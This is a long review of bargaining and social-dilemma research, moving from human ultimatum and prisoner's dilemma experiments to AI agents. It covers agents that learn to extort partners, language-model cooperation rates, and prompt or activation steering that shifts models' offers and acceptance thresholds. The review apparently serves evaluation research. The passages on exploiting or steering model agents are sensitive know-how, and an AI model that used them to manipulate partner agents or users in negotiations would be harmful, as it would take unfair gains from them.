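Joseph Henrich also led a project that ran such experiments in 15 small-scale societies. Güney and Newell cite his work as evidence that the pattern holds across cultures. Fehr and Henrich are more careful, claiming only that responders in industrialised societies very often refuse offers below 20%.

Someone who turns down 2 dollars out of 10 gives up very little, so people might behave differently when more money is involved. In a 1999 study by Lisa Cameron, Indonesian players divided a sum worth three months of their income. An offer of 20% would have been worth about 18 days' income. Fehr and Henrich concluded from this study, and from American experiments with 100 dollars, that large stakes changed the results little or not at all.

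Responders refuse low offers often enough to make them unprofitable. In one experiment that Fehr and Henrich describe, responders refused an offer of 20% with a probability of 0.8. A proposer who offered 20 out of 100 therefore kept 80 only one time in five, for an average of 16. An even split would have earned the proposer close to 50, since hardly anyone refuses one.

A taker would do better in other groups. In *High-testosterone men reject low ultimatum game offers* (Burnham, 2007), 26 male graduate students at Harvard played an ultimatum game over 40 dollars. All of them had taken at least two semesters of graduate microeconomics, including some game theory. Proposers could offer only 25 dollars or 5, and 20 of the 26 students were willing to accept 5. Offering 5 dollars earned a proposer 35 × 20/26, or about 27 dollars on average, while offering 25 could earn no more than 15. Fifteen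 of the students chose the low offer. It would have earned less than 15 dollars on average only if more than 57% of responders had refused it, and 23% did.

### Taking away the power to refuse

A proposer in the ultimatum game may offer half out of fairness or out of fear that the responder will refuse a smaller share. In the dictator game the receiver cannot refuse, so this fear cannot explain what a player gives. Fehr and Fischbacher (2003) report in *The nature of human altruism* that dictators give much less on average than proposers offer, and conclude that the possibility of refusal plays a decisive role in proposers' offers.

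A game can score higher on efficiency while giving receivers worse offers. The dictator game scores higher than the ultimatum game because no deal can fail in it, whereas some responders in the ultimatum game refuse. But receivers can expect much better offers in the ultimatum game.

Competition between responders weakens their power to refuse without removing it. Fehr and Henrich describe an experiment by Fischbacher, Fong and Fehr in which one proposer made a single offer to one, two or five responders. If several accepted, a computer picked one at random to receive the offered amount, and the others got nothing. The deal failed only if every responder refused.

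| Number of responders | Average share going to responders |
|---|---|
| One | About 40% |
| Two | 20% |
| Five | About 15% |

Responders also refused less often when they had competitors. The probability of refusing an offer of 20% fell from 0.8 with one responder to 0.15 with five. If five responders each refuse independently with probability 0.15, all five refuse less than once in 10,000 games. The efficiency score for such offers would therefore rise from 20% to nearly 100%, while the responders' share of the money fell by more than half.

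The responders still cared as much about fairness. Those who expected all the others to refuse a greedy offer refused it as often as responders who had no competitors. The rest knew that someone else would probably accept, in which case refusing would not cost the proposer anything.

### Responders with a visible record

In theory, a responder can profit from refusing if later proposers hear about it. Fehr and Fischbacher tested whether people act on this. Players divided 10 units in each of ten games, with a different partner each time. In each game, responders stated the smallest amount they would accept. In one condition, proposers knew nothing about the responder's past, and in the other they could see which offers the responder had refused. Each player took part in both conditions.

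When proposers could not at first see responders' records, the responders' average threshold was about 3 units. It jumped to more than 4 as soon as the records became visible, and proposers had to raise their offers. When the order was reversed, thresholds fell immediately after the switch. Of the 94 responders, 82% set a higher threshold when proposers could see their record, and the others kept theirs roughly constant.

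A responder can earn more over ten games by setting a higher threshold. Accepting 3 units every time yields 30, while refusing 3 in the first game and then receiving 4 in each of the other nine yields 36. The immediate jump in thresholds suggests that responders understood this in advance and did not need to learn it by trial and error.

Güney and Newell got a different result with a *mini-ultimatum game*, in which the proposer has only two options. One was always 8 units for the proposer and 2 for the responder, written (8, 2). The other varied, and sometimes the proposer had no alternative. The table shows how often responders refused (8, 2) in three experiments.

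| The proposer's other option | Proposer chose, single anonymous games | Coin toss chose | Proposer chose, repeated games with a public record |
|---|---|---|---|
| (5, 5) | 60% | 37% | 52% |
| (2, 8) | 42% | 33% | 38% |
| (10, 0) | 18% | 15% | 23% |
| None | 14% | 22% | 49% |

In the repeated version, 96 responders each played two games with one proposer and then two with another. Before responders changed partners, the experimenters announced everyone's decisions to the whole group. Güney and Newell expected responders to refuse (8, 2) more often than in anonymous games when the proposer could have offered an even split, because a reputation for toughness would now be valuable. But responders refused it 52% of the time, which did not differ significantly from the 60% in those games.

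The two experiments may be compatible. In Fehr and Fischbacher's experiment, the average threshold rose from about 3 to just over 4, so the visible record mattered most for offers of 3 or 4 units. Güney and Newell's game had no such offers. Someone with a threshold of 3 already refuses an offer of 2 and would still refuse it with a threshold of 4.

When the proposer had no alternative to (8, 2), the public record raised refusals from 14% to 49%. Refusals were most common at the start of a relationship. Among responders who faced this game in their first round with a proposer, 74% refused with their first partner and 62% with their second. Among those who faced it in the second round with the same partner, 42% and 17% refused. Each of these four figures comes from about 24 people, so they are imprecise. Güney and Newell think responders refused to show new partners what they would not accept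 in later rounds, even though refusing took 8 units from a proposer who could not have offered anything else.

Tham, Hashimoto and Karasawa (2021), in *The Effect of Impression Formation on Rejection in the Ultimatum Game*, varied whether a refusal could affect later offers. They recruited 199 people online in Japan, who believed they were playing ten rounds with another participant. The partner was a program that offered 200 of 1,000 coins in at least eight rounds, although it could have offered 500. The researchers told some players that the two sides would take turns deciding, so a refusal might influence the next offer, and told the others that the proposer had fixed all ten offers at the start.

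People refused unfair offers significantly more often when they thought they could influence later ones. Tham and colleagues' statistical model implies that players refused roughly 70% of unfair offers in that case, and roughly half when they believed the offers were already fixed. The typical difference between two players was larger than the effect of being able to influence the proposer.

### Refusals that cannot deter

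Deterrence therefore explains some refusals, but not the half that players in Tham and colleagues' study made when they believed nothing could change. It also cannot explain refusals in single anonymous games.

Some responders may simply want to punish the proposer. Tham and colleagues tried to separate this motive, *retribution*, from deterrence. They reasoned that responders who were unsure about a proposer's character would refuse offers to teach the proposer to make better ones, while those who were certain the proposer was nasty would refuse out of revenge. If so, growing certainty should have increased refusals mainly among players who could not influence later offers. It had no significant effect on refusals, whether or not players could influence later offers, although players who were more certain reported a stronger wish to retaliate.

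Toshio Yamagishi and colleagues had studied the question in 2009 by varying whether a refusal reduced the proposer's payoff. According to Tham and colleagues, people refused unfair offers more often when it did. Part of the motive was therefore to take money from the proposer. But people who refuse when the proposer loses nothing can't be punishing anyone financially, and in a single anonymous game they can't be deterring anyone either.

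People also care how an offer was chosen. When a coin toss chose between (8, 2) and (5, 5), 37% of Güney and Newell's responders refused (8, 2), compared with 60% when they thought the proposer had chosen it. The money was the same, so the difference reflects what responders thought of the proposer's intentions. Intentions don't fully explain the refusals, though, because even when a coin toss chose the offer, more people refused (8, 2) when the alternative was (5, 5) than when it was (10, 0).

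Some people will pay to punish unfairness that did not affect them. Fehr and Fischbacher describe a game in which one player divides 100 units with a recipient who has nothing and cannot refuse. A third player, who has 50 units, can then spend some of them to punish the divider, who loses 3 units for each unit spent. When the divider gave less than half, 55% of third players paid to punish, spending more the less the divider gave.

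Fehr and his co-authors call this disposition *strong reciprocity*. A strong reciprocator rewards people who behave fairly and punishes people who don't, even when doing so leaves them worse off and they can expect nothing in return. On this view, refusing a low offer is altruistic, because the refuser gives up money to enforce a rule that helps others.

Yamagishi and colleagues (2012), in *Rejection of unfair offers in the ultimatum game is no evidence of strong reciprocity*, tested one consequence of that account. If people punish and reward out of a single preference for fairness, those who refuse unfair offers should also be more generous and more likely to repay trust. They had the same people play the ultimatum game, the dictator game, the prisoner's dilemma and a trust game, in which one player can repay another's generosity. They found no correlation between refusing unfair offers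 and any cooperative behaviour they measured in the other games. Based on the players' answers to questions afterwards, they suggest that people refuse low offers to avoid accepting an inferior status.

Burnham's study fits an explanation based on status. The six students who refused 5 dollars had an average testosterone level of 383 picomoles per litre of saliva, compared with 251 among the 20 who accepted. In many species, testosterone is associated with seeking dominance. With only six refusers, though, the study is weak evidence on its own. Burnham predicted the difference from a theory that people evolved to protect their reputations in small groups, where others would remember who had backed down. He thinks people react the same way in a laboratory, even though nobody there will remember.

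Fehr and Henrich reject that theory, arguing that people who responded automatically to low offers would not distinguish between situations as well as responders do. In the reputation experiment, responders changed their thresholds as soon as the rules changed. In the experiment with competing responders, they refused less often when refusing was unlikely to hurt the proposer. After a different kind of anonymous experiment, Fehr and Henrich also asked 120 people whether they had believed the instructions about anonymity and new partners, and 96% said they had.

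These findings show that people adjust to their situation, but the adjustment may be incomplete. For example, someone might set a threshold of 3 in anonymous games out of a habit formed in repeated dealings, and still raise it to 4 on learning that others were watching. The increase is good evidence of strategic thinking, but it does not explain why the threshold started at 3, when a person who cared only about money would set it at the smallest possible amount.

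### People facing extortion programs

In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, a learner that cares only about its own score usually ends up cooperating with an extortioner. Hilbe, Röhl and Milinski tested whether people do the same in *Extortion subdues human players but is finally punished in the prisoner’s dilemma* (2014). Sixty biology students each played 60 rounds against a computer program. They were not told what kind of opponent they had or how many rounds there would be. The payoffs were the usual 5, 3, 1 and 0 points, with each point worth 10 cents.

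Two of the four programs were extortionate, with extortion factors of 3 and 1.5. The other two were generous and lost 3 or 1.5 times as much as the person did when the pair fell short of full cooperation. Against all four, people could expect to earn the most by cooperating in every round.

Most participants did not cooperate fully with the extortionate programs. They cooperated in 34.2% of rounds against extortionate programs and in 67.7% against generous ones. In the last ten rounds, a third of those facing extortion never cooperated, compared with one person in 30 facing generosity.

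The extortionate programs outscored their human partners, as the theory guarantees, but the generous programs earned over 18% more than the extortionate ones. When people facing the strongly extortionate program cooperated 10% less, the program lost about 0.29 points a round and the people lost about 0.11. The ratio of these losses is close to the 3 that the program was designed to enforce.

Hilbe and colleagues considered two explanations. People may have needed more than 60 rounds to discover that cooperating earned them more, or they may have understood this and refused to reward an unfair partner. The researchers favour the second because the generous programs were just as complicated and offered similar incentives, yet people learned to cooperate with them. More than half of the participants also said in a questionnaire that concern for equality had affected their decisions.

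A simpler habit, mostly copying the partner's last move, could explain much of the gap. People cooperated in 81.1% of rounds after their partner had cooperated and in 22.0% after their partner had defected. The extortionate programs defected in the first round and never cooperated after both sides had defected, so people with this habit would have cooperated with them less often. Such people would resist extortion without noticing that the gains were unequal, which can't be seen from any single move.

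Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2016), in *Extortion can outperform generosity in the iterated prisoner's dilemma*, had 256 students play against either the strongly extortionate or the strongly generous program. Half the students played 60 rounds before the game could end, and half played 500. In each group, the researchers told half the students that their opponent was a fixed computer program and told the others only that it was a fixed opponent.

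The extortionate program earned more than the generous one only when people played 500 rounds and knew they were facing a program. In that case it averaged 2.94 points a round, 30% more than the generous program's 2.26. People cooperated at similar rates with both, about 68% and 65%. Their cooperation with the extortionate program rose from 56% in the first 100 rounds to 76% in the last 100.

Neither lengthening the games nor telling people they faced a program was enough by itself to make extortion earn more than generosity. In short games against a known program, the two strategies earned about the same. In long games against an unidentified opponent, generosity earned clearly more, and people cooperated less with the extortionate program as the rounds went on. This is evidence against the idea that Hilbe and colleagues' students had only needed more time to learn.

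The next table compares the strong programs in the two experiments. For the shorter game, the human scores come from participants' average pay. For the longer game, they are calculated from the ratio each program enforces, which the observed scores closely matched. The last column shows the share of the available surplus over mutual defection that the pair realised.

| Program and conditions | Program's points per round | Person's points per round | Surplus realised |
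|---|---|---|---|
| Extortionate, 60 rounds, opponent not identified | 1.92 | 1.28 | 30% |
| Generous, 60 rounds, opponent not identified | 2.37 | 2.80 | 79% |
| Extortionate, 500 rounds, known program | 2.94 | 1.65 | 65% |
| Generous, 500 rounds, known program | 2.26 | 2.75 | 75% |
| Extortionate, if the person always cooperated | 3.73 | 1.91 | 91% |

When people resisted, the extortionate program scored 49 percentage points below the generous one on surplus. When they mostly gave in, the gap was only 10 percentage points, although they still earned 1.1 points a round less than they would have with the generous program. An efficiency score therefore becomes less useful for detecting extortion as people become more compliant.

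Wang and colleagues suggest that people demand less fairness from a machine than from a person. Participants may also have given in because refusing would not deter a fixed program. The experiment cannot separate these explanations, and Wang and colleagues ask whether people would respond the same way to a human who used a fixed strategy. Some participants never became more cooperative, even after 500 rounds with a known program.

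### People who extort other people

People seldom use extortion strategies on each other unless something in the situation favours doing so. In *Extortion strategies resist disciplining when higher competitiveness is rewarded with extra gain*, Becks and Milinski (2019) offered a 10-euro bonus for outscoring a partner in a repeated prisoner's dilemma. Some players then behaved like extortioners and beat their partners. Because their partners often responded by defecting, these players earned significantly less from the game than cooperative players did in a group without the bonus, and only the bonus made extortion worthwhile. The extortioners did not become more cooperative as the game went on, even though their partners gave up earnings to resist them.

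Resistance also fails when one side has more power. In *Asymmetric Power Boosts Extortion in an Economic Experiment* (2016), some players held a stronger position than their partners in a treatment that allowed players to be replaced. Thirteen of the 29 stronger players turned to extortion. They averaged 27.1 cents and their partners 16.1, while both kinds of player averaged 22.1 in the other groups. A score based on the pair's total would therefore be about 2% lower with extortion (43.2 cents instead of 44.2), although the partner's income was 27% lower.

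A visible record can help an extortioner as well as a responder. *Human players manage to extort more than the mutual cooperation payoff* (D'Arcangelo, Andreozzi and Faillo, 2021) uses a game in which only the second player can gain by exploiting the other. The first player does best by cooperating as long as the second cooperates more than a quarter of the time, so the second can defect fairly often and still be worth cooperating with.

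Players met a new partner in every round. In one version, first players could see only what their current partner had done in the previous round. They could refuse to cooperate with anyone who had just defected, which made defecting unprofitable. None of the 27 second players in this version earned more than the 4 points they would have earned from constant mutual cooperation.

In the other version, first players saw how often their partner had cooperated in all earlier rounds, so a second player could build a record of cooperating just often enough. When people chose their moves round by round, 10 of 29 second players averaged more than 4 points. When people chose a fixed rule for a computer to follow, 17 of 29 did, and the most popular rule was to cooperate three times in four.

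Fehr and Fischbacher's responders used their records to obtain larger offers, which made the division more equal, while the second players in this experiment used theirs to make it less equal. In both experiments, the advantage went to the player whose past behaviour others could see and had to accept as given.

### Putting a score on human refusals

Most laboratory experiments measure only the immediate loss from a refusal, because the players never meet again and the researchers record a single decision.

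Fehr and Fischbacher give a rare estimate of how a refusal changes a proposer's next offer. They had ten proposers play ten rounds, each with a new responder every round. After a refusal, proposers raised their next offer by 7% of the sum being divided. In this design the higher offer went to a different responder, so the one who refused could not recover the money. If a responder turned down 20 out of 100 and the increase lasted, later responders would need three offers to gain, between them, as much as the first gave up.

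The refusal left the two players 100 worse off in total. A higher offer does not recover this by itself, since it only moves money from one player to the other, but it can do so if it makes future refusals less likely. Suppose refusals persuade a proposer to switch from offering 20, which responders refuse 80% of the time, to offering 50, which they always accept. The average surplus rises from 20 to 100 in each later game, so two such games more than make up for one refused deal. If all the later responders are compliant, nothing is recovered, because they would have accepted 20 anyway.

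Scores for single games miss this benefit, but giving credit for every refusal would also be a mistake. About half of the responders in Güney and Newell's repeated game refused when the proposer had no other option, and Tham and colleagues' players refused offers that they thought nobody could change. These results do not show that an agent should refuse in such cases. A refusal should get credit for deterrence only if the proposer, or someone who learns of the refusal, can still make a better offer.

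Human refusal rates are also useful for judging proposers. Replacing a compliant partner with responders who refuse at human rates would make most takers look worse on both income and efficiency. The result would depend heavily on whose refusal rates were used, however. A low offer would have been profitable with Burnham's economics students, or with five competing responders.

Comparing an agent with a single human threshold can't show whether it refuses too much, because human thresholds depend on the conditions. In Fehr and Fischbacher's experiment, letting proposers see responders' past decisions raised the smallest share responders would accept from about 30% to more than 40%. A 40% threshold would have been unusually strict when past decisions were hidden, but ordinary when they were visible.

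Most of these data come from people who believed they were dealing with another person. In Wang and colleagues' study, participants resisted extortion when they did not know what their opponent was, but many gave in over 500 rounds when they knew it was a program. Refusal rates from games between people may therefore overstate how firmly people would resist a machine they know will not change its behaviour.

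## AI agents in ultimatum games and repeated dilemmas

People often reject low offers even when refusing costs them money. Computer agents do so only if their design or training leads them to. Some agents start with no concept of fairness and learn by trial and error to raise a numerical score (*reinforcement learning*). Language models learn mainly from human writing, which includes much discussion of fairness and the ultimatum game.

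### Agents that shape how a partner learns

A typical reinforcement learner looks for the best reply to its partner's current behaviour and ignores that the partner is learning too. An agent that uses *opponent shaping* chooses its behaviour partly for its effect on what the partner learns.

Suppose Ana never cooperates just after Omar has defected, and cooperates 55% of the time just after he has cooperated. If Omar cooperates at random in a share q of rounds, then with the usual prisoner's dilemma payoffs he averages 1 + 1.2q − 0.55q² points. His average rises steadily from 1 at q = 0 to 1.65 at q = 1, so a learner in his position ends up cooperating every time, and Ana then averages 3.9. An ordinary learner in her position would find that always defecting against a cooperator scores 5 and would switch to it. Omar would then learn to defect again, and both would get 1. A shaping agent keeps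 the 55% rule because it takes Omar's learning into account.

LOLA, short for "learning with opponent-learning awareness", is an early algorithm of this kind that Foerster and colleagues introduced in 2018. Let V₁ and V₂ be the two agents' long-run payoffs, and let θ₁ and θ₂ be the numbers that determine their strategies. An ordinary learner adjusts θ₁ to raise V₁(θ₁, θ₂). A LOLA agent instead tries to raise

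V₁(θ₁, θ₂ + η × ∂V₂/∂θ₂)

The second entry is the partner's strategy after one learning step of size η. Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, point out that such methods must assume a particular learning rule for the partner. This assumption becomes inconsistent if the partner is also a shaper.

M-FOS (Lu et al., 2022) does not need that assumption. It treats a long period of the partner's learning as a single game and searches for the behaviour that earns the highest total reward over that whole period. The method requires fixed roles, with one agent updating its strategy often and the other slowly.

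Meulemans and colleagues argued in 2025 that agents like these extort their partners because a partner that adapts to raise its own score will cooperate for a small share of the gain, as in Press and Dyson's simulations.

### From mutual extortion to cooperation

Two extortioners with fixed rules hold each other to the payoff from mutual defection, but two that are still learning can do better. If each agent's rule gives the other a higher payoff for cooperating, both learn to cooperate more. Meulemans and colleagues argued that this mutual pressure leads to cooperation if the agents train with a mixture of ordinary learners and other shapers, meaning agents that influence how their partners learn. The ordinary learners give them a reason to abandon mutual defection, and the other shapers push them from extortion to cooperation.

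Weis and colleagues at Google tested whether the same thing happens when nobody assigns the roles. Their agents adapt during a game by reading its history (*in-context learning*). Training also changes the agents' stored parameters, but more slowly, so each agent is both a fast learner and a slow learner.

Each agent played 100-round prisoner's dilemmas, half of them against another learning agent and half against simple programs. Each program was defined by five randomly drawn probabilities of cooperating, one for the first round and one for each possible outcome of the previous round. Nobody told the agents which kind of partner they faced.

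Agents trained this way learned to cooperate under both learning algorithms tested. They ended up defecting if they trained only against each other or knew from the start whom they were facing. An agent that already knows its partner doesn't need to adapt during the game, so the partner has little opportunity to shape its behavior.

The researchers then reproduced the process in stages. They first trained an agent against only the simple programs, and it learned to identify a partner's habits and find the best reply within a single game. They then froze that agent and trained a new one against it, which learned to extort the frozen agent and took the larger share of the points. When two agents that had learned to extort trained against each other, both became more cooperative, within games and from one game to the next.

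The frozen agent lost out because it was good at finding the best reply to whatever its partner did. A deployed system that adapts within a conversation but no longer changes its parameters could lose out for a similar reason. The result on cooperation is also limited, because Weis and colleagues used small networks and a game in which mutual cooperation gives both sides the same payoff. In a game where many unequal divisions are also efficient equilibria, mutual pressure might lead the agents to any of them.

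### Language models in repeated dilemmas

Language models differ widely in how they respond to a partner's moves. Affonso (2026), in *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, tested 25 models from seven developers on 38 games, including several versions of the prisoner's dilemma. Cooperation rates ranged from 1.5% for OpenAI's GPT-5 Nano to 71.5% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. Rates also changed between generations. Among OpenAI's smaller models, the rate fell from 50.3% for GPT-4o Mini to 1.5% for GPT-5 Nano, while in Google's Flash series it rose from 8.3% for Gemini 2.0 to 56.8% for Gemini 3.

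To a self-interested partner, a model's overall rate matters less than how it responds to cooperation and defection. The table gives Affonso's figures for four models. The last two columns show what a partner would average per round, calculated from those figures and the usual payoffs.

| Model | Cooperates after partner cooperates | Cooperates after partner defects | Partner's average if it always cooperates | Partner's average if it always defects |
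|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 92.8% | 4.5% | 2.78 | 1.18 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 77.5% | 2.8% | 2.33 | 1.11 |
| GPT-5 Nano | 2.1% | 1.0% | 0.06 | 1.04 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 14.3% | 22.2% | 0.43 | 1.89 |

A partner does best by cooperating with the first two models and defecting against the others. Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta, is the most exploitable of the four because it cooperates more often with partners who defect. The calculation is approximate because the percentages combine results from several games and many opponents.

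The models played games with a known length of ten rounds. Gemini 3 Pro cooperated more than half the time through the ninth round and never in the tenth, when its partner could no longer retaliate. Claude Opus 4.6 cooperated in 56.9% of final rounds. If Gemini 3 Pro defects in the last round against a cooperating partner, it gets 5 and the partner gets 0. That outcome is on the Pareto frontier, so a test of Pareto efficiency would not count it as a failure.

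These figures need some caution because the nine most capable models played each game only once against each opponent. Those opponents were all fixed programs, whereas the smaller models also played each other, so the gap between Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5 Nano partly reflects different opponents. Affonso also reports 51,906 trials in total but lists 54,560 for one part of the study and about 3,300 for the other.

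Other tests found much less cooperation when models played only once. *A Science of Cooperation Infrastructure*, by Tewolde, describes CoopEval, a 2026 benchmark in which six language models play each other in social dilemmas. Recent models consistently defected in single-round games, with or without extended reasoning. On a scale from 0 (everyone defects) to 1 (everyone cooperates), the models averaged 0.072 in single-round games, 0.587 in repeated games, and 0.801 when they could sign contracts that made payments depend on each side's actions.

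The scale, like other efficiency scores, does not show how the players divide the gains. With the standard payoffs, a round in which one player exploits the other averages 2.5 points per player, which would score 0.75. Tewolde argues that evaluations should also measure who benefits and who bears the costs, and is studying whether these arrangements leave weaker agents open to exploitation.

### What language models offer

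*Divergent Minds, Convergent Baselines* (Teo, 2026) reviews fifteen studies that compare language models with people in strategic games. In bargaining games, the models generally made more equal offers than people and rejected fewer unfair ones. A player that offers even splits and refuses almost nothing is an accepter, which scored 100% on efficiency in every earlier tournament.

The review is better evidence for the direction of the difference than for its size. Teo could rarely get magnitudes from the studies' abstracts, and the summary table gives no rejection rates for the ultimatum game. Two of the fifteen studies had no human comparison, and several others used published human results instead of recruiting participants.

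Affonso found that Anthropic's models offered 40–50% of the money in the ultimatum game, while people offer 40% on average. The newest OpenAI models in the study offered less. A model might offer 40% because it values fairness or because it expects low offers to be rejected. A tester could separate these explanations by telling the model that the responder will accept any offer and seeing whether its offer falls.

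The dictator game comes close to testing how much an agent takes from a compliant partner, because the receiver cannot refuse and fear of refusal can't explain any giving. *Understanding the Mechanism of Altruism in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found that Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model from Meta, gave away 46.4% on average, compared with about 28% for human dictators. But when the prompt described the decision-maker as selfish instead of generous, the average fell from 49.1% to 22.1%. A user could therefore make the model keep much more by changing one word, and an efficiency score would be the same either way.

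Modest demands can lower efficiency. Affonso also had models play a game in which both sides write down a claim and get nothing if the claims add up to more than the total. Anthropic's models claimed 32–41% on average. If two of them made claims in that range, between 18 and 36 of every 100 units would go unclaimed. Against an opponent that claims 55%, the same claims would secure a deal but leave the opponent with the larger share.

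### What language models accept

Researchers commonly measure a model's acceptance threshold either by asking the model for the smallest amount it would accept or by presenting many offers and finding where it starts to accept most of them. *Decision and Gender Biases in Large Language Models* (2025) uses the second method, with 100 repetitions per configuration. It defines the *switching point* as the lowest offer that the model accepts more than half the time.

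To interpret play in the game, that study uses a standard model of fairness by Fehr and Schmidt. A responder who would get x while the proposer gets more values the deal at

x − α × (proposer's amount − x)

where α measures how much the responder dislikes being behind. For a division of 100 units, the responder refuses any offer below α/(1 + 2α) of the total. A threshold of 10 corresponds to an α of 0.125, a threshold of 30 to 0.75, and a threshold of 40 to 2. As the threshold approaches 50, α grows without limit.

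In *Interpreting and Steering LLM Agents for Social Simulations*, Fan, Murugan and colleagues (2026) offered 40 copies of Llama-3.3-70B per condition between 10 and 100 out of 100 tokens. Without special instructions, the copies began to accept offers at about 30 tokens. When the prompt gave them an altruistic personality, they accepted offers as low as 10. A proposer that knew this could cut its offer by two-thirds and still get a deal every time.

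The evidence on extended reasoning is less direct, but it mostly supports the textbook prediction. Teo's review cites a 2024 study by Kitadai and colleagues, which found that models with higher reasoning ability played the ultimatum game more like the theoretical solution and less like people. A player that follows the theoretical solution is a taker in both roles. Another study in the review found that GPT-3.5 bargained much like people, while GPT-4 was closer to the theoretical solution. If the trend continues, newer models could move from accepters to takers, and their efficiency scores against each other would stay at 100%.

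Reasoning doesn't always lower the threshold, however. Fan and colleagues gave Llama-3.3-70B worked examples with step-by-step reasoning before asking for its decision. Its threshold varied from about 10 to about 40 with the number of examples that ended in acceptance, so the effect of reasoning depended on its content.

### Steering fairness inside a model

Researchers can also change a model's behaviour by altering its internal activity while it generates an answer. Zhang and colleagues compared that activity under the generous and selfish prompts. They used a *sparse autoencoder*, a tool that breaks the activity into simpler, often interpretable features, and picked the 2,048 features most strongly linked to the difference.

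To test whether the features affected the decisions, they kept the generous prompt but set some features to their values under the selfish prompt. Changing the features associated with multistep reasoning reduced giving by 10.3 percentage points, while changing those associated with quick, intuitive judgements reduced it by 1.0 point.

They then combined the features into a single adjustment and applied it to other games without further training. Adjusting the model toward generosity raised both its offers in the ultimatum game and the smallest offer it would accept, and adjusting it toward selfishness lowered both. The adjustment thus moved the model between something like a refuser and something like a taker. In people, generosity and refusing unfair offers don't necessarily go together. In the experiments by Yamagishi and colleagues described earlier, refusing unfair offers was unrelated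 to generosity in other games.

Fan and colleagues also adjusted a model's internal activity, but defined altruism the opposite way. They labelled every accepted offer "high altruism" and every rejected one "low altruism", then trained a detector to tell them apart. By using the detector to steer Llama-3.3-70B, they could set the model's threshold anywhere from about 30 to about 60.

Making a model more generous in Zhang and colleagues' experiment made it harder to exploit, while making a model more altruistic in Fan and colleagues' experiment made it easier to exploit. A developer who relied only on labels like "generous" or "altruistic" could get the reverse of what they wanted. At the upper end of Fan and colleagues' range, a responder with a threshold of 60 refuses 55 out of 100. No value of α produces that refusal, because accepting would give the responder more than the proposer. A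 threshold of 60 is closer to the greedy threshold discussed earlier than to a demand for fairness.

### Whether people want a model to refuse for them

When a model bargaining on someone's behalf rejects an offer, that person forgoes the money offered. Niszczota and Antoniou (2026), in *Do people expect different behavior from large language models*, asked 2,658 people in the United Kingdom and the United States to rate how socially appropriate various decisions would be. The researchers compared ratings of decisions people made themselves with those of decisions language models made for them. Participants could earn a bonus for choosing the most common answer, so the ratings show what people think others approve of.

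When the receiver could not refuse, people rated a model's offers as less appropriate than the same offers from a person. They considered it more appropriate to reject an offer from a model than one from a person, and they considered a rejection by a model no less appropriate than one by a person. Building a model that turns down unfair offers therefore does not seem to violate a norm.

Niszczota and Antoniou also cite an experiment by Dvorak and colleagues in which people raised their minimum acceptable offer when a language model was the proposer. People may have given in to a known extortion program because they had 500 rounds to learn how much they lost by resisting, whereas the responder in a single ultimatum game sees the unfair offer directly and gives one answer.

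### A test in which refusal has no effect

Rejecting an offer can deter a proposer only if the proposer loses something. In *Towards the Scalable Evaluation of Cooperativeness in Language Models*, Chan, Riché and Clifton (2023) used a version of the ultimatum game that economists call the *impunity game*, in which a responder who refuses loses their own share but the proposer keeps theirs. They wanted realistic stories instead of abstract rules, and found it extremely difficult to write convincing reasons why the proposer would lose their share too.

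Suppose the proposer offers 20 out of 100. If the responder refuses in the ordinary game, the responder loses 20 and the proposer loses 80. In the impunity game, the responder still loses 20, but the proposer keeps 80. A self-interested proposer who knows that the responder will refuse anything below 40 offers 40 in the ordinary game and the minimum in the impunity game. Repeating the impunity game gives the proposer no reason to offer more, because refusals never reduce the proposer's payoff.

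An efficiency score correctly counts these refusals as a loss. Moving from (80, 0) to (80, 20) would help the responder and hurt nobody, and refusing does not lead a self-interested proposer to make better offers.

Chan and colleagues found that, among versions of GPT-3 (an early OpenAI model) trained to follow instructions, larger ones recommended rejecting stingy offers more often. In the impunity game, a user who refuses an offer gets nothing while the other side still gets everything it asked for, so recommending refusal more often doesn't necessarily make a model harder to exploit. Chan and colleagues interpret such refusals as a response to injured reputation, which fits this game better than deterrence does.

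They described some interactions as one-off and others as repeated indefinitely, and found no significant difference in behaviour in any game. In the prisoner's dilemma, this suggests the models were not thinking strategically about the future. The impunity game provides very little evidence of this, because a self-interested responder should accept in both cases.

Writers can supply the missing reason for the proposer's loss. For example, two charities might apply for a joint grant that the funder pays only if both sign the same budget, so if one refuses, neither gets anything. But Chan and colleagues' experience suggests that testers would have to check such stories carefully. Reviewers rejected 285 of the 400 division stories that a language model wrote, most often because the proposer had no authority to divide the item. When Chan and colleagues checked the accepted stories themselves,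 they found faults in about 28% of them.

### Prompts and training data

Small changes in a prompt's wording can have large effects on a model's choices. In one of Fan and colleagues' experiments, the model chose between a sure 50 tokens and an even chance of winning a prize that ranged from 10 to 180 tokens. Calling the model "barely risky" had no effect, but calling it "slightly risky" lowered the smallest prize it would gamble for from about 125 tokens to 20–25. Chan and colleagues found that asking the largest GPT-3 model to act as a game theorist sharply reduced how often it chose equal splits.

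An example in the instructions can also suggest an answer. The responder's instructions in *When Experimental Economics Meets Large Language Models* (2025) include a sample game in which the proposer keeps $60 and offers $40, and the responder accepts. The next question asks for the smallest amount the model would accept. If the model answers $40, the tester can't easily tell whether that is its threshold or whether it has repeated the number in the example.

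Measurements are less precise when there are few units to split. *Decision and Gender Biases in Large Language Models* used totals from 2 to 10 units. With 2 units, the only offer that gives both sides something is an even split, so the game cannot be used to test how a responder treats a low but positive offer. With 10 units, a measured threshold of 3 could mean that the responder requires anything from just over 20% to 30%.

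Another problem is that the models have probably encountered these games before. *Sparks of Rationality* (2026) tested language models with every unfair whole-number offer for several totals. Steering the models towards sadness or disgust made most of them reject more offers, as those emotions do in people. The study suggests this may be because descriptions of the ultimatum game and its emotional effects are common in training data. If so, the models may be reproducing a known result instead of showing a tendency that would carry over to a real negotiation.

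Teo goes further and proposes that models retrieve the textbook solution to a familiar game, whereas people work out an answer with limited time and attention. But a model that retrieved the textbook solution to the dictator game would keep everything, and Llama-3.1-8B gave away almost half. Training data also contain descriptions of how people actually play and advice to share fairly. The prompt may determine which of these a model follows.

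Testers could learn more by giving a model both the ordinary game and the impunity game, in which refusing does not reduce the proposer's payoff, with the same offers in unfamiliar stories. Yamagishi and colleagues found in 2009 that people refuse more often when refusing costs the proposer money. If a model refuses equally often in both games, its refusals do not depend on their effect on the proposer. If it refuses mainly in the ordinary game, and more often when the relationship will continue, deterrence becomes a plausible explanation.

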